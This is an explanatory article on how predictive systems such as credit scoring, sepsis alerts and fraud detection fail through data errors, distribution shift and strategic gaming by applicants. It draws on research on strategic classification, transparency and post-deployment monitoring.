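# Erroneous and gamed inputs to predictive systems, and the trade-off with transparency

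## What a predictive system assumes about its inputs

A predictive system is software that uses what can be observed about a person now to estimate something that can't yet be observed, such as whether a borrower will repay. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sort job applicants, welfare programmes to identify poor households, and courts to inform bail decisions. The input data can be wrong by accident, as when a clerk mistypes a figure or a database drops a record, or because the person being assessed has altered them to get a loan or a job. Deliberate alteration raises a policy question as well as an engineering one, because people can only game a rule they know something about, and the operator has some control over how much they know.

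### Features, rule and threshold

A feature is a piece of input data about a person or case, such as income or the number of calls made in a week. The true outcome is what the system tries to predict. To build the system, an operator collects past cases for which it has both, such as last decade's borrowers with their incomes and repayment histories. A learning algorithm then fits a formula that turns the features into a score. The operator picks a threshold, and everyone who scores at or above it gets a yes. The formula and threshold together are the decision rule. The decision boundary is the set of feature values at which the answer switches from no to yes.

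A credit-scoring formula can be as short as *a* + *bx*, the score used in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennesy, 2024). Here *x* is a feature of the borrower, and *a* and *b* are numbers estimated from past borrowers. A standard function converts the score into a probability of repayment. The lender in the paper lends to everyone, whatever their score, and sets each interest rate so that the loan earns, on average, what a riskless investment would. If the riskless rate is 5% and the lender recovers 40 cents on the dollar from a defaulter, a borrower with a 90% chance of repaying is charged about 12.2%, and one with a 95% chance about 8.4%. So a better-looking *x* can save money even for someone who would have got the loan anyway.

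A simpler lender is enough for most purposes. It uses one feature, *x*, which is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across its applicants. Applicants repay if, and only if, their *x* is 60 or more. The lender has learned this from past borrowers and approves everyone at or above 60. Out of every 100 applicants, it lends to the 40 who will repay and rejects the 60 who would not, so it makes no errors. Real lending is never this clean, because the chance of repayment rises gradually with the score. The simplification is useful because any later error must come from a change in the applicants or in the data about them.

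### The same-distribution assumption

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the standard assumption in machine learning that new cases follow the same distribution as the training cases. A distribution describes which combinations of features and outcomes occur, and how often. If past and future loan applicants come from the same distribution, a rule that did well on a large sample of past applicants will probably do well on future ones.

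This condition also requires that the *x* on the form be the *x* the applicant actually has. Gamba and Hennesy make this explicit by using separate symbols for the true feature and the reported feature. Their historical borrowers had no reason to inflate *x*, because nobody was using it to set interest rates at the time, so the old data are clean. New applicants do have a reason, and the lender sees only what they report.

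*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) makes the same point more generally by treating a person's features as a function of the decision rule. The training data record how people behave when nothing depends on it, and people may behave differently once the rule is used to make decisions about them.

### Accident and strategy

Suppose a software fault at the lender takes 10 points off one record in ten, at random. Most of these errors don't change the lender's decision, because only applicants whose true *x* lies between 60 and 70 can drop below the line. Those applicants make up a tenth of the total, so the lender wrongly refuses 1% of all applicants.

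Now suppose the software works correctly, but any applicant can easily add up to 10 points to the figure the lender sees. Applicants below 50 still can't reach the cutoff of 60, and those at 60 or above don't need to add anything. Those in between all report 60 and get loans. The lender therefore wrongly approves 10% of applicants, and since it now makes 50 loans per hundred applicants instead of 40, a fifth of its loans go bad.

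Moving the threshold is a good test of which problem a lender has. If the lender raises it from 60 to 70, the software fault still affects the same records, because the fault doesn't depend on the rule, but the inflated reports now come from people between 60 and 70. Accidental errors come from the record-keeping, or from changes in the world since the training data was collected, while strategic errors are responses to the rule. A lender that measures a stable fault once can keep correcting for it, but a measurement of how people respond to one rule may be a poor guide to how they will respond to the next.

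Björkegren and colleagues use the contrast to distinguish their problem from an older one called covariate shift, a form of distribution shift in which the mix of applicants changes for outside reasons but the link between features and outcomes usually stays the same. Manipulation changes that link. Before applicants inflated their reports, everyone who reported between 60 and 70 repaid; afterwards, only half did. An accident, such as the faulty software, can also damage the link, but not because the lender adopted the rule.

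### Gaming, forgery, improvement, correction

Raising a reported number does not always harm the lender. Suppose *x* measures an applicant's financial cushion, which the lender estimates from bank statements, and one applicant's statement shows an *x* of 55, below the lender's cutoff. If that figure is accurate, she might borrow money from a cousin for the week the statement covers, edit the statement, or spend a year paying off her credit card and raise her true *x* to 60. If the statement left out an account and her true *x* is 65, she might have the record corrected. In each case the reported number crosses the cutoff, and the lender cannot tell from the number why it rose.

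Borrowing the cousin's money and editing the statement are both gaming, which means changing or falsifying features to get a better decision without changing the true outcome. Hardt and colleagues reserve the word for tactics that are neither dishonest nor against the rules, which would exclude the forgery. The distinction doesn't affect the lender's accuracy, since both applicants default, but forgery is fraud and carries risks that a cousin's loan does not. Paying off the card is improvement, which means changing a feature in a way that also makes the true outcome better. Fixing the record is correction, which makes the decision more accurate without changing any fact about the applicant. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) counts both improvement and correction as benefits of telling people how a system works, to be weighed against any gaming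 that results.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, measure the distinction as the average true outcome after people have responded to the rule minus the average before. If the difference is positive, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise it encourages gaming. With the simple lender, 40% of applicants would repay at the start. If everyone between 50 and 60 borrows from a cousin, 40% would still repay, so the difference is zero. If they all reach a genuine 60 by saving, 50% would repay, a gain of ten percentage points.

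Designing a rule that encourages people to improve requires knowing what causes what. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that screens job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects (code that volunteers write and share publicly). Contributing may make people better engineers, in which case a rule that rewards it will produce better engineers. Or good engineers may just tend to contribute, in which case a candidate who contributes more before applying is no better an engineer than she was. A correlation among past applicants is consistent with both explanations. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who designs a rule that encourages improvement must have solved a causal problem of this kind, whether or not they describe it that way. Dropping every feature that is merely a symptom of ability doesn't avoid the problem, because a rule based on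 a symptom can still encourage improvement if working on the underlying cause makes the symptom easier to change.

They also note that the two words imply a moral judgment, usually the operator's. Someone who gets around a bad rule may fit the definition of gaming and still have a reasonable justification.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Gaming is possible because most features are proxies for something that nobody can measure directly. A lender can't observe whether a borrower will be willing and able to repay next year, but it may be able to observe phone records. According to Björkegren and colleagues, digital lenders in the developing world turn phone use into credit scores because past patterns of use predict repayment. Hardt and colleagues give an example from school admissions. Studies have found that children do better at school when their parents own more books, so an admissions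 office could in theory count books. Parents who knew this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Owning many books was a sign of a certain kind of household, and buying them doesn't give a household its other characteristics.

The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audits in British universities. Goodhart's version is more useful here because it concerns regularities, and a learned decision rule is a regularity that someone uses to make decisions.

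Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law applies even to genuine regularities, because they can depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Book counts predicted school success when no admissions office counted books. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, take a model trained on clean data, let later applicants manipulate their features at a known cost, and show that the unadjusted model then predicts outcomes that are too good. In their setup, other things equal, people most distort the features with the largest weights.

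Goodhart's "tend to" allows for exceptions. Gamba and Hennesy find that the estimates from clean data stay stable when the true *x* has no power to predict repayment, though this case is of little use to a lender. If every borrower inflates by the same amount, the order of applicants stays the same, and the lender can lower *a* to allow for the inflation and predict as well as if manipulation were impossible. Predictions suffer when some applicants inflate and others don't, because a given reported figure then no longer corresponds to one true figure.

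### What there is to disclose

Disclosure means giving someone outside the operating organisation information about the decision rule, and transparency is the policy of doing so. Cofone and Strandburg object to the habit of treating disclosure as all or nothing. An operator can choose what to release and to whom. The main options for the simple lender are as follows.

| What the lender discloses | What it amounts to here | Who might receive it |
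|---|---|---|
| List of features | "We use *x*" | Applicants, the press |
| Weights | How much each point of *x* adds to the score | Regulators, researchers |
| Threshold | "We approve at 60" | Applicants |
| Whole model | Everything needed to recompute any decision | An auditor, or a court under a confidentiality order |
| Explanation of one decision | "You had 55; with 60 we would have approved you" | The refused applicant |
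| Error rates | Share of good borrowers refused and of bad ones approved, overall and by group | The general public |

The disclosures in the table differ greatly in how useful they are for gaming the system. Error rates give an applicant at 55 nothing to act on. From the list of features, she learns what to change but not by how much. The explanation of a single decision states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, and is known as a counterfactual explanation. With only one feature, it reveals the entire rule, even though it seems the most modest disclosure in the table. With hundreds of features, it would reveal much less, perhaps one point on the decision boundary. The audience matters as much as the content, since an auditor can read the whole model without any applicant learning about it.

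### The question in dispute

Pressure for openness comes partly from the law. Björkegren and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems that use their data. They also warn that the more clearly people know how their behaviour affects a decision, the more easily they can manipulate it. A similar problem arises in computer security, where attackers craft inputs to fool a classifier. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports experiments in which attackers could do better by matching the defender's choice of whether to protect its model, so merely disclosing that choice may reduce the defender's security.

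It is less obvious how far this applies to loans and jobs, because an attacker of that sort can change much of the input, while a loan applicant can't change her age. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a disclosure seriously raises the risk of gaming only if four conditions all hold. The proxy must be loose enough to leave room for gaming, the disclosure must concern features that people can change, people must gain more from changing them than they give up, and the change must raise the score without raising the person's real eligibility. They also suspect that operators cite gaming when they want to hide bias or poor design. As an example of routine secrecy, they give New York City's school admissions lottery. Officials have kept its workings from parents, partly on the ground that parents would game it.

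Secrecy may not even achieve what its defenders want. Hardt and colleagues observe that information leaks and that outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) adds that when a rule is hidden, people try to learn it and then game whatever they think they have learned. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) describes settings in which the operator gains by being open, because people respond to a well-chosen rule by improving and their responses show the operator which features cause the outcome.

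With the simple lender, a refused applicant needs to know the cutoff of 60 to check that the lender treated her like everybody else, and an applicant with 55 points needs the same number to know that he must fake five more. People disagree about how often real systems are like this, and how often an operator could disclose enough for applicants to check their treatment without disclosing enough for them to fake their inputs.

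## Errors and changed conditions that nobody intended

A predictive system can fail even when nobody is trying to game it. A clerk leaves a field blank, a supplier changes a file format, a hospital buys a different thermometer, or a recession changes who can afford to repay. The simple lender, with its cutoff of 60, can illustrate the effect of each.

### Wrong, missing and misread entries

Most formulas can't handle a missing value, so the software has to fill one in. Suppose 5% of the lender's records arrive without an *x*. If the engineers fill in the average, 50, the lender refuses all of these applicants, including the 40% who would have repaid, so it wrongly refuses 2% of all applicants. If they fill in 70, the lender approves everyone in this group and wrongly approves 3% of all applicants. The default value therefore sets the lender's policy on people with incomplete records, though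 probably nobody there ever discussed it.

Systems that read free text don't need a default value for missing information, but gaps can still make their output worse. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) tested several language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text) on medical questions with parts of the patient's record removed. Of two models that are now old, GPT-4o performed steadily whichever part was missing, while Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse without the patient's past medical history.

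Changes of unit or format do more damage, because they affect every record at once. If the lender's data supplier starts sending *x* in hundredths of a point, an applicant's 55 arrives as 5,500. Almost everyone clears the cutoff of 60, and about 60% of the loans go bad. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, which proposes a monitoring scheme for medical AI, lists incompatible data types and inconsistent measurements among the faults that can appear once a system is in use. The lender has a good chance of noticing an error of a factor of 100, but might miss a weekly figure in a monthly field.

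Instruments add their own errors. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, mention pulse oximeters (clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin), temperature monitors and blood pressure monitors among the devices whose use can bias medical data. An instrument's readings may scatter around the true value or be consistently too high or too low. Suppose the lender's bank statement scanner reads 3 points low on one bank's layout. The lender will then refuse every customer of that bank whose true *x* is between 60 and 63, and scanning more of the bank's statements won't correct the error.

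### What random error costs

Random scatter is easier to analyse. Suppose a lender wants to predict an amount *y*, such as its profit on a loan, and the true relation is *y* = 2*x* plus influences unrelated to *x*. The scale is set so that *x* has an average of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the average) of 1. The lender sees only *x* + *u*, where *u* is a random error unrelated to anything else. This error has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.25, so a typical error is half a unit.

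A rule fitted to clean data has the correct slope, 2. Given the noisy figure, it predicts 2(*x* + *u*), which adds 2*u* to its error. The average square of 2*u* is 4 × 0.25 = 1.0, so the noise raises the rule's mean squared error by 1.0.

Suppose the lender now refits the rule to noisy data. Only part of the variation in the reported figure is real variation in *x*, so the best-fitting slope is the original slope multiplied by the real share, 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6. The extra error is 2*x* − 1.6(*x* + *u*), or 0.4*x* − 1.6*u*. Its average square is 0.16 × 1 + 2.56 × 0.25 = 0.8.

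| Data used to fit the rule | Slope | Added squared error, clean inputs | Added squared error, noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Noisy | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

No straight-line rule based on the noisy figure can do better than 0.8, so retraining recovers only a fifth of the loss. The refitted rule also underrates the best applicants and overrates the worst. Someone whose true *x* is 2 should get a prediction of 4 but gets 3.2 on average, and someone at −2 gets −3.2 instead of −4. If an engineer later fixes the source of the noise without refitting the rule, the slope of 1.6 is wrong for the clean data and adds 0.16 to the error.

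Better measurement reduces the added error more than retraining does here. If the lender averages two independent readings, the error variance halves to 0.125 and the clean rule's added error falls to 0.5. Averaging works because the errors are as likely to be high as low.

### A changed population and a changed relation

Sometimes every entry is correct and the system fails anyway, because the people or their circumstances differ from those in the training data. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines dataset shift as a difference between training and test data in the joint distribution of the inputs *x* and the outcome *y*. That distribution is a product of two parts:

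P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y*|*x*)

P(*x*) describes how common each value of the features is. P(*y*|*x*) describes how likely each outcome is among people who have those features. Covariate shift is a change in P(*x*) alone. Engineers usually call a change in P(*y*|*x*) concept drift.

Suppose the lender opens a branch in a poorer town, where *x* is spread evenly from 0 to 80. The lender approves the quarter of applicants who are at 60 or more, and they all repay. P(*x*) has changed a lot, but the lender makes no errors because its rule is correct at every value of *x*. But real rules are approximations that tend to fit worst where past cases were scarce, and a new population can be concentrated there.

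Medical imaging models often become less accurate at new hospitals. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which were less accurate on data from outside the place that developed them. Nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the condition higher than a random patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes the losses to differences in scanners, imaging protocols and patients. Some models had relied on marks left by a particular scanner, which didn't predict disease at other hospitals.

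Now suppose the lender's applicants stay the same, but a recession means that borrowers need an *x* of 70 to keep up their payments. P(*x*) is the same as before, but P(*y*|*x*) has changed for everyone between 60 and 70. They still get loans but can't keep up the payments, so 10 of every 40 loans end in default. The lender couldn't detect this change from the application forms.

### Why these failures are silent

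A scoring formula returns a number for any value entered, even a wrong one. Suppose a lender computes −12 + 0.2*x* and converts it to a probability of repayment with the standard logistic function. An applicant with *x* = 60 gets 50%, and one with *x* = 55 gets about 27%. If the supplier changes units and 55 becomes 5,500, the score rises to 1,088 and the probability of repayment is indistinguishable from 100%.

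The probability summarises what happened to past borrowers with similar figures. It doesn't show whether this applicant's figure is right, or whether borrowers still behave as they did. An operator needs another source to learn either, and many operators have none. According to *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, many institutions use AI without monitoring it long term, so a model can stay in service while its performance falls.

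### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations.

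Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. Most of the gap seems to come from how each side defined the outcome. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it used a less clinically meaningful definition. A model can therefore be trained to predict a different outcome from the one a hospital cares about, even if every entry in its data is correct.

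Soon afterwards, COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and the number of daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The study didn't measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

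Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. Even at the best site, about three-quarters of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. The scores were also not comparable between sites. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had used Emory's threshold. As of August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

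### Michigan's benefit-fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to detect fraudulent benefit claims. MiDAS was largely rule-based, meaning that people wrote the conditions for a fraud finding instead of having an algorithm learn them from past cases. But hand-written rules depend on their inputs just as much as learned ones do.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency let the system make fraud findings with no human review. The agency later re-examined 22,427 of these findings and concluded that 93% were wrong, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. One cause was missing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a major fault in importing data into MiDAS. The agency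 often accused people without all the information it needed to judge them.

Another cause of errors was averaging a worker's wages over a quarter. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, called for a review of all the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's fraud cases, as Michigan Public (2016) reported, and the agency moved on to some 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but staff had partly handled. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the results for the first 14,454. The agency reversed 47.5% of them, and in 72% of the reversals it had averaged quarterly wages. A worker who earns $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter and is then laid off has an average of $500 a week for the whole quarter. The average makes it look as if she earned $500 in weeks when she earned nothing and truthfully claimed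 benefits.

About 40,000 people faced false accusations, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), and a class action settled for $20 million. A false finding looked the same in the agency's records as a true one until somebody reopened the case. Even among the findings that staff had handled, nearly half were wrong.

### Typing errors in messages to language models

Unlike a credit formula, a language model takes prose as input, and almost anything about that prose might affect the output. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed patients' messages to clinicians in nine ways that left the medical facts alone, such as adding typos or extra spaces or making the language more dramatic. They gave the messages to four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, and recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage at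 home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

These models give varying answers even to identical messages, so the team measured that variation first and subtracted it. On whether to manage at home, the changes flipped an extra 7.3% of recommendations on average. Typos flipped 7.0%, with no clear tendency towards less care, roughly like random noise. Dramatic language flipped 12.9% and raised the share of recommendations that moved from more care to less by 6.5 percentage points. Extra spaces, which a faulty web form could easily add, raised that share by 3.6 points.

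In a further test on 1,333 cases, presented as simulated conversations and written summaries, Gourabathina and colleagues found that typos lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points. These were all laboratory tests, and they did not track what happened to patients. A small language model made some of the changes and classified the replies, and clinicians' answers were available for only some of the messages. The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less affected by such changes.

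*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) tested clinicians and models on altered cases, and the models changed their treatment advice more than the clinicians did when only gender or style had changed. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) notes that language models cope with slang and typos better than earlier software did, but can give too much weight to irrelevant details in a patient's history.

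### Performance loss after deployment

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) is the best recent measurement of a deployed system over time. It covers the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, which estimates the chance that a patient will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. Staff at the US Veterans Health Administration use the score to decide who needs closer attention. Kolla, Linn and colleagues recomputed it with its original formula for every year from 2016 to 2020 and compared it with what happened to the patients, using 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans.

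Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, 18.3% of those scored in 2016 were later hospitalised or died, compared with 14.3% of those scored in 2020. The researchers estimate that this change amounted to 18,288 additional false alarms. Performance didn't change significantly between 2016 and 2018, so most of the decline came with the pandemic.

Such a loss can stay hidden. The score classified 89.9% of all patients correctly at both the start and the end, and the average predicted risk was 3.7% in both years. But the actual rate of hospitalisation or death fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. In both years, the top tenth contained about 48% of the patients who had a bad outcome, so the formula still ranked people about as well as before. There were fewer bad outcomes among the same number of flagged patients, which accounts almost exactly for the drop from 18.3% to 14.3% in the share of flagged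 patients who had one. Most of the decline therefore came from the outcome becoming less common among patients with the same scores. The inputs had also shifted, especially those that record visits and hospital stays, but the decline remained when Kolla and colleagues refitted the formula without the shifted inputs.

Predictions can worsen more where the thing being predicted changes quickly. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud-detection models on four successive periods. Between the first and the last, their F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are correct, fell by 24% to 30%. Retrained models scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher than models that were not retrained, but their scores also fell from one period to the next.

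Performance doesn't inevitably decline. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports only a modest drop in AUC when a model that predicts deaths after surgery went into live use. *High Time for Pathology AI* discusses a study that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns against reading that figure as the share of deployed tools that will degrade. The CAN score was stable for only two years, which suggests that a good record so far is weak evidence of how a model will perform next year.

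### The checks and what they miss

The simplest check is range validation, which rejects values that can't be right. It stops the 5,500, but not a 55 that should have been 65, or a blank that the software has already replaced with 50. The software fault described earlier takes 10 points off one in ten of the lender's records. A range check catches it only where the true *x* was below 10 and the result is negative, and the lender would have refused those applicants anyway. The applicants whom the fault harms have a true *x* between 60 and 70, and their recorded figures in the 50s look plausible. Still, an engineer who sees a few negative numbers might find the fault.

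Statistical tests for shift compare a group of recent inputs with a group of older ones, so they can detect changes that no single record reveals, but they need enough data. The software fault lowers the average *x* from 50 to 49. With 1,000 applicants, that fall is unremarkable because chance alone typically moves the average by about 0.9. The fall stands out with 10,000 applicants, when chance typically moves the average by only about 0.3.

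Subasri and colleagues built a test of this kind for a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They ran the records of old and new patients through a trained model and compared the outputs, so they didn't have to wait for outcomes. The test detected differences between academic and community hospitals, and a change in how often one hospital performed two kinds of blood test. One of the shifts it detected coincided with a fall of 0.26 in AUC for patients with diseases of the nervous system, a serious loss that an average over all patients could easily hide. The test found no shift for the pandemic as a whole, but a moving 14-day window did show one in April 2020.

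A shift in the inputs and a loss of accuracy can each occur without the other. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* notes that a large change in inputs can be harmless or harmful depending on where it falls relative to the decision boundary. Any good test for input shift would detect the lender's new branch, which causes no errors, but would miss the recession, in which a quarter of the loans go bad. The same paper cites research in which adjusting a model for the wrong type of shift made its probabilities less accurate.

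Abstention means that the system declines to score a case unlike those it was built on and passes it to a person. *From model failure to system harm* recommends that operators define in advance which inputs are outside the tested conditions and track how often they occur, though it says nobody has yet validated its scheme in practice. Abstention also leaves some cases without a usable score. On the developer's advice, hospitals using Epic's second sepsis model ignore its scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. At the four sites in the 2026 validation, between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases met the criteria in that hour without a blood count, so the model could not help with them. Nor does abstention catch errors that turn one ordinary-looking record into another.

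Monitoring outcomes is the most direct check, since it compares predictions with what happened, and it is the only one of the four that can detect the recession. But it is slow, because the CAN score's outcomes take 90 days to arrive and a borrower may take years to default. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating medical AI, recommends monitoring substitutes in the meantime, such as the distribution of predicted risks. At the Veterans Health Administration, the average predicted risk would not have helped, because it was the same at the end as at the start.

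Outcomes are also often missing for the people affected by an error. The lender's software fault causes it to refuse good borrowers, who then have no loan to repay. Everyone it approves repays, so its record looks perfect. Similarly, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* observes that once radiologists stop reading the X-rays that software has classified as normal, the software's readings can no longer be compared with theirs in the usual way. The paper suggests that radiologists keep reading a random selection. In the same way, a lender could approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, although this would cost money.

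Finally, the operator has to track a measure that matters for how the model is used. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* ran a model that forecasts admissions from an emergency department on six years of later data. Its average daily error in forecasting the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42, even though its AUC rose from 0.860 in training to an average of 0.875 afterwards. AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, so it doesn't change if every patient's predicted risk is too high by the same amount. The bed forecast does change, because it is the sum of those risks.

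### Why the same checks often miss gaming

All four checks work best on errors that are large, common or strange. A person who falsifies an entry has reason to avoid all three kinds. An applicant whose true *x* is 55 and who knows the cutoff is 60 might report 62. That figure is within range, and the lender has approved many people at 62, so an abstention rule would not flag it.

A test for shift may work better if the gaming is widespread and clumsy. If every applicant between 50 and 60 reports exactly 60, the lender will see nobody in the 50s and a spike at the cutoff. But if only one in ten of these applicants adds about seven points, and their reported numbers vary, the average for all applicants rises by less than a tenth of a point. By monitoring outcomes, the lender will eventually see extra defaults among borrowers who reported figures in the low 60s. A mild recession would also produce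 extra defaults, and the lender can't tell gaming from a recession without checking individual claims.

Falsified entries also don't average out as random errors do. In the example with a slope of 2, random errors with a variance of 0.25 add 1.0 to the squared error, and so does a group of applicants who each add half a unit to their *x*. Across 100 applicants, the random errors largely cancel, and the average prediction is typically off by about 0.1. If all 100 applicants add half a unit, the average prediction is too high by 1.0, and a larger group would not reduce that error. If the lender asks everyone for another bank statement, the scanner's random errors will partly cancel, but an applicant who forged the first statement will forge the second one to match.

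## How people alter their data to get a better decision

An applicant who inflates a figure usually has a reason for choosing the amount. If his true *x* is 55 and the cutoff is 60, he needs five more points, and a sixth would add effort and risk for no gain. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules for people who reason this way. Its basic model is a game in which an operator announces a rule and people then decide what to report. An operator can use the model to estimate how much gaming a rule will attract and choose the rule accordingly.

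### A game in two moves

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before responding. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) uses such a game to design spam filters. The email provider leads by choosing the filter's weights, and the senders follow by rewriting their messages. For each message, a sender weighs the loss from being blocked against a penalty for rewriting, which rises with the square of the distance between the old version and the new one. The provider chooses the weights that will do best on the rewritten messages.

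Brückner and Scheffer considered two other ways to model the contest. In the first, the provider assumes that spammers want to harm it as much as possible. Spammers want to make money, so a filter built for this worst case is often too cautious. In the second, the provider assumes that both sides act at the same time, without seeing each other's choice, although spammers can probe a filter by sending test messages.

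Hardt and colleagues gave the game the form that much later work uses. A person with features *x* can change them to *y* at a manipulation cost *c*(*x*, *y*), which is what the person must spend in money, effort or risk. Let *f*(*y*) be 1 if the rule approves *y* and 0 if it doesn't, and measure costs so that approval is worth 1. The person's best response is then

Δ(*x*) = the *y* that maximises *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

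(Hardt and colleagues score a refusal as −1, so approval is worth 2 in their version, but this only changes the units.) Someone whom the rule already approves changes nothing. Someone whom it would refuse looks for the cheapest *y* that it approves, and moves there if the cost is less than the value of approval. An operator who knows the costs can work this out for everybody, and picks the rule *f* with the highest value of

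P[*f*(Δ(*x*)) = *h*(*x*)]

Here *h*(*x*) is the true outcome. Hardt and colleagues call the highest achievable value the strategic maximum. Because *h* depends on the original *x*, every change a person makes to their data in this model is gaming, and nobody can improve their true outcome.

When a system uses several features, which ones people change depends on how the cost grows with the size of the change. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows that if each unit of a feature has a fixed cost, people change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. Suppose a credit score gives 3 points for a unit of income and 1 point for an extra bank account. If faking a unit of income costs $60 and opening an account costs $10, applicants will open accounts, because each point then costs $10 instead of $20. With Brückner and Scheffer's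 squared cost, the first small change to any feature costs almost nothing, so a sender changes many features a little, in proportion to their weights.

### The simple lender at 60 and at 70

Suppose that faking each point of *x* costs an applicant a tenth of the loan's value, and that an applicant who would exactly break even goes ahead. Nobody will pay more for a loan than it is worth, so nobody will add more than 10 points.

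With the cutoff at 60, applicants between 50 and 60 get approved by giving false figures, and 10% of the lender's decisions are wrong, as before. A lender that anticipates this can set the cutoff at 70. Applicants between 60 and 70 then give false figures to reach it, but those below 60 can no longer do so. The lender now makes no errors, because it approves exactly the 40 applicants in every hundred who will repay. A quarter of those 40 have still given it false figures.

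With a cutoff of 70, however, some qualified people must pay to alter their data to get a loan. An applicant with a true *x* of 61 must add nine points, which costs nine-tenths of what the loan is worth to her. If she is too honest to do it, the lender refuses her. Total spending on faking is the same under both cutoffs, since ten in every hundred applicants spend half a loan's value each on average, but raising the cutoff from 60 to 70 shifts that spending from people who will default to people who would repay.

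### When a near-optimal rule can be computed

With one feature, the lender can find the best cutoff by trying them all. With many features there are too many possible rules for that, but Hardt and colleagues proved that the problem is still manageable if the manipulation cost is separable, meaning that it has the form

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}

A person who changes their features pays the price of the new set, *c*₂, minus a credit for the features they already have, *c*₁. For example, a family with 50 books that wants to look like a family with 100 pays for 50 more.

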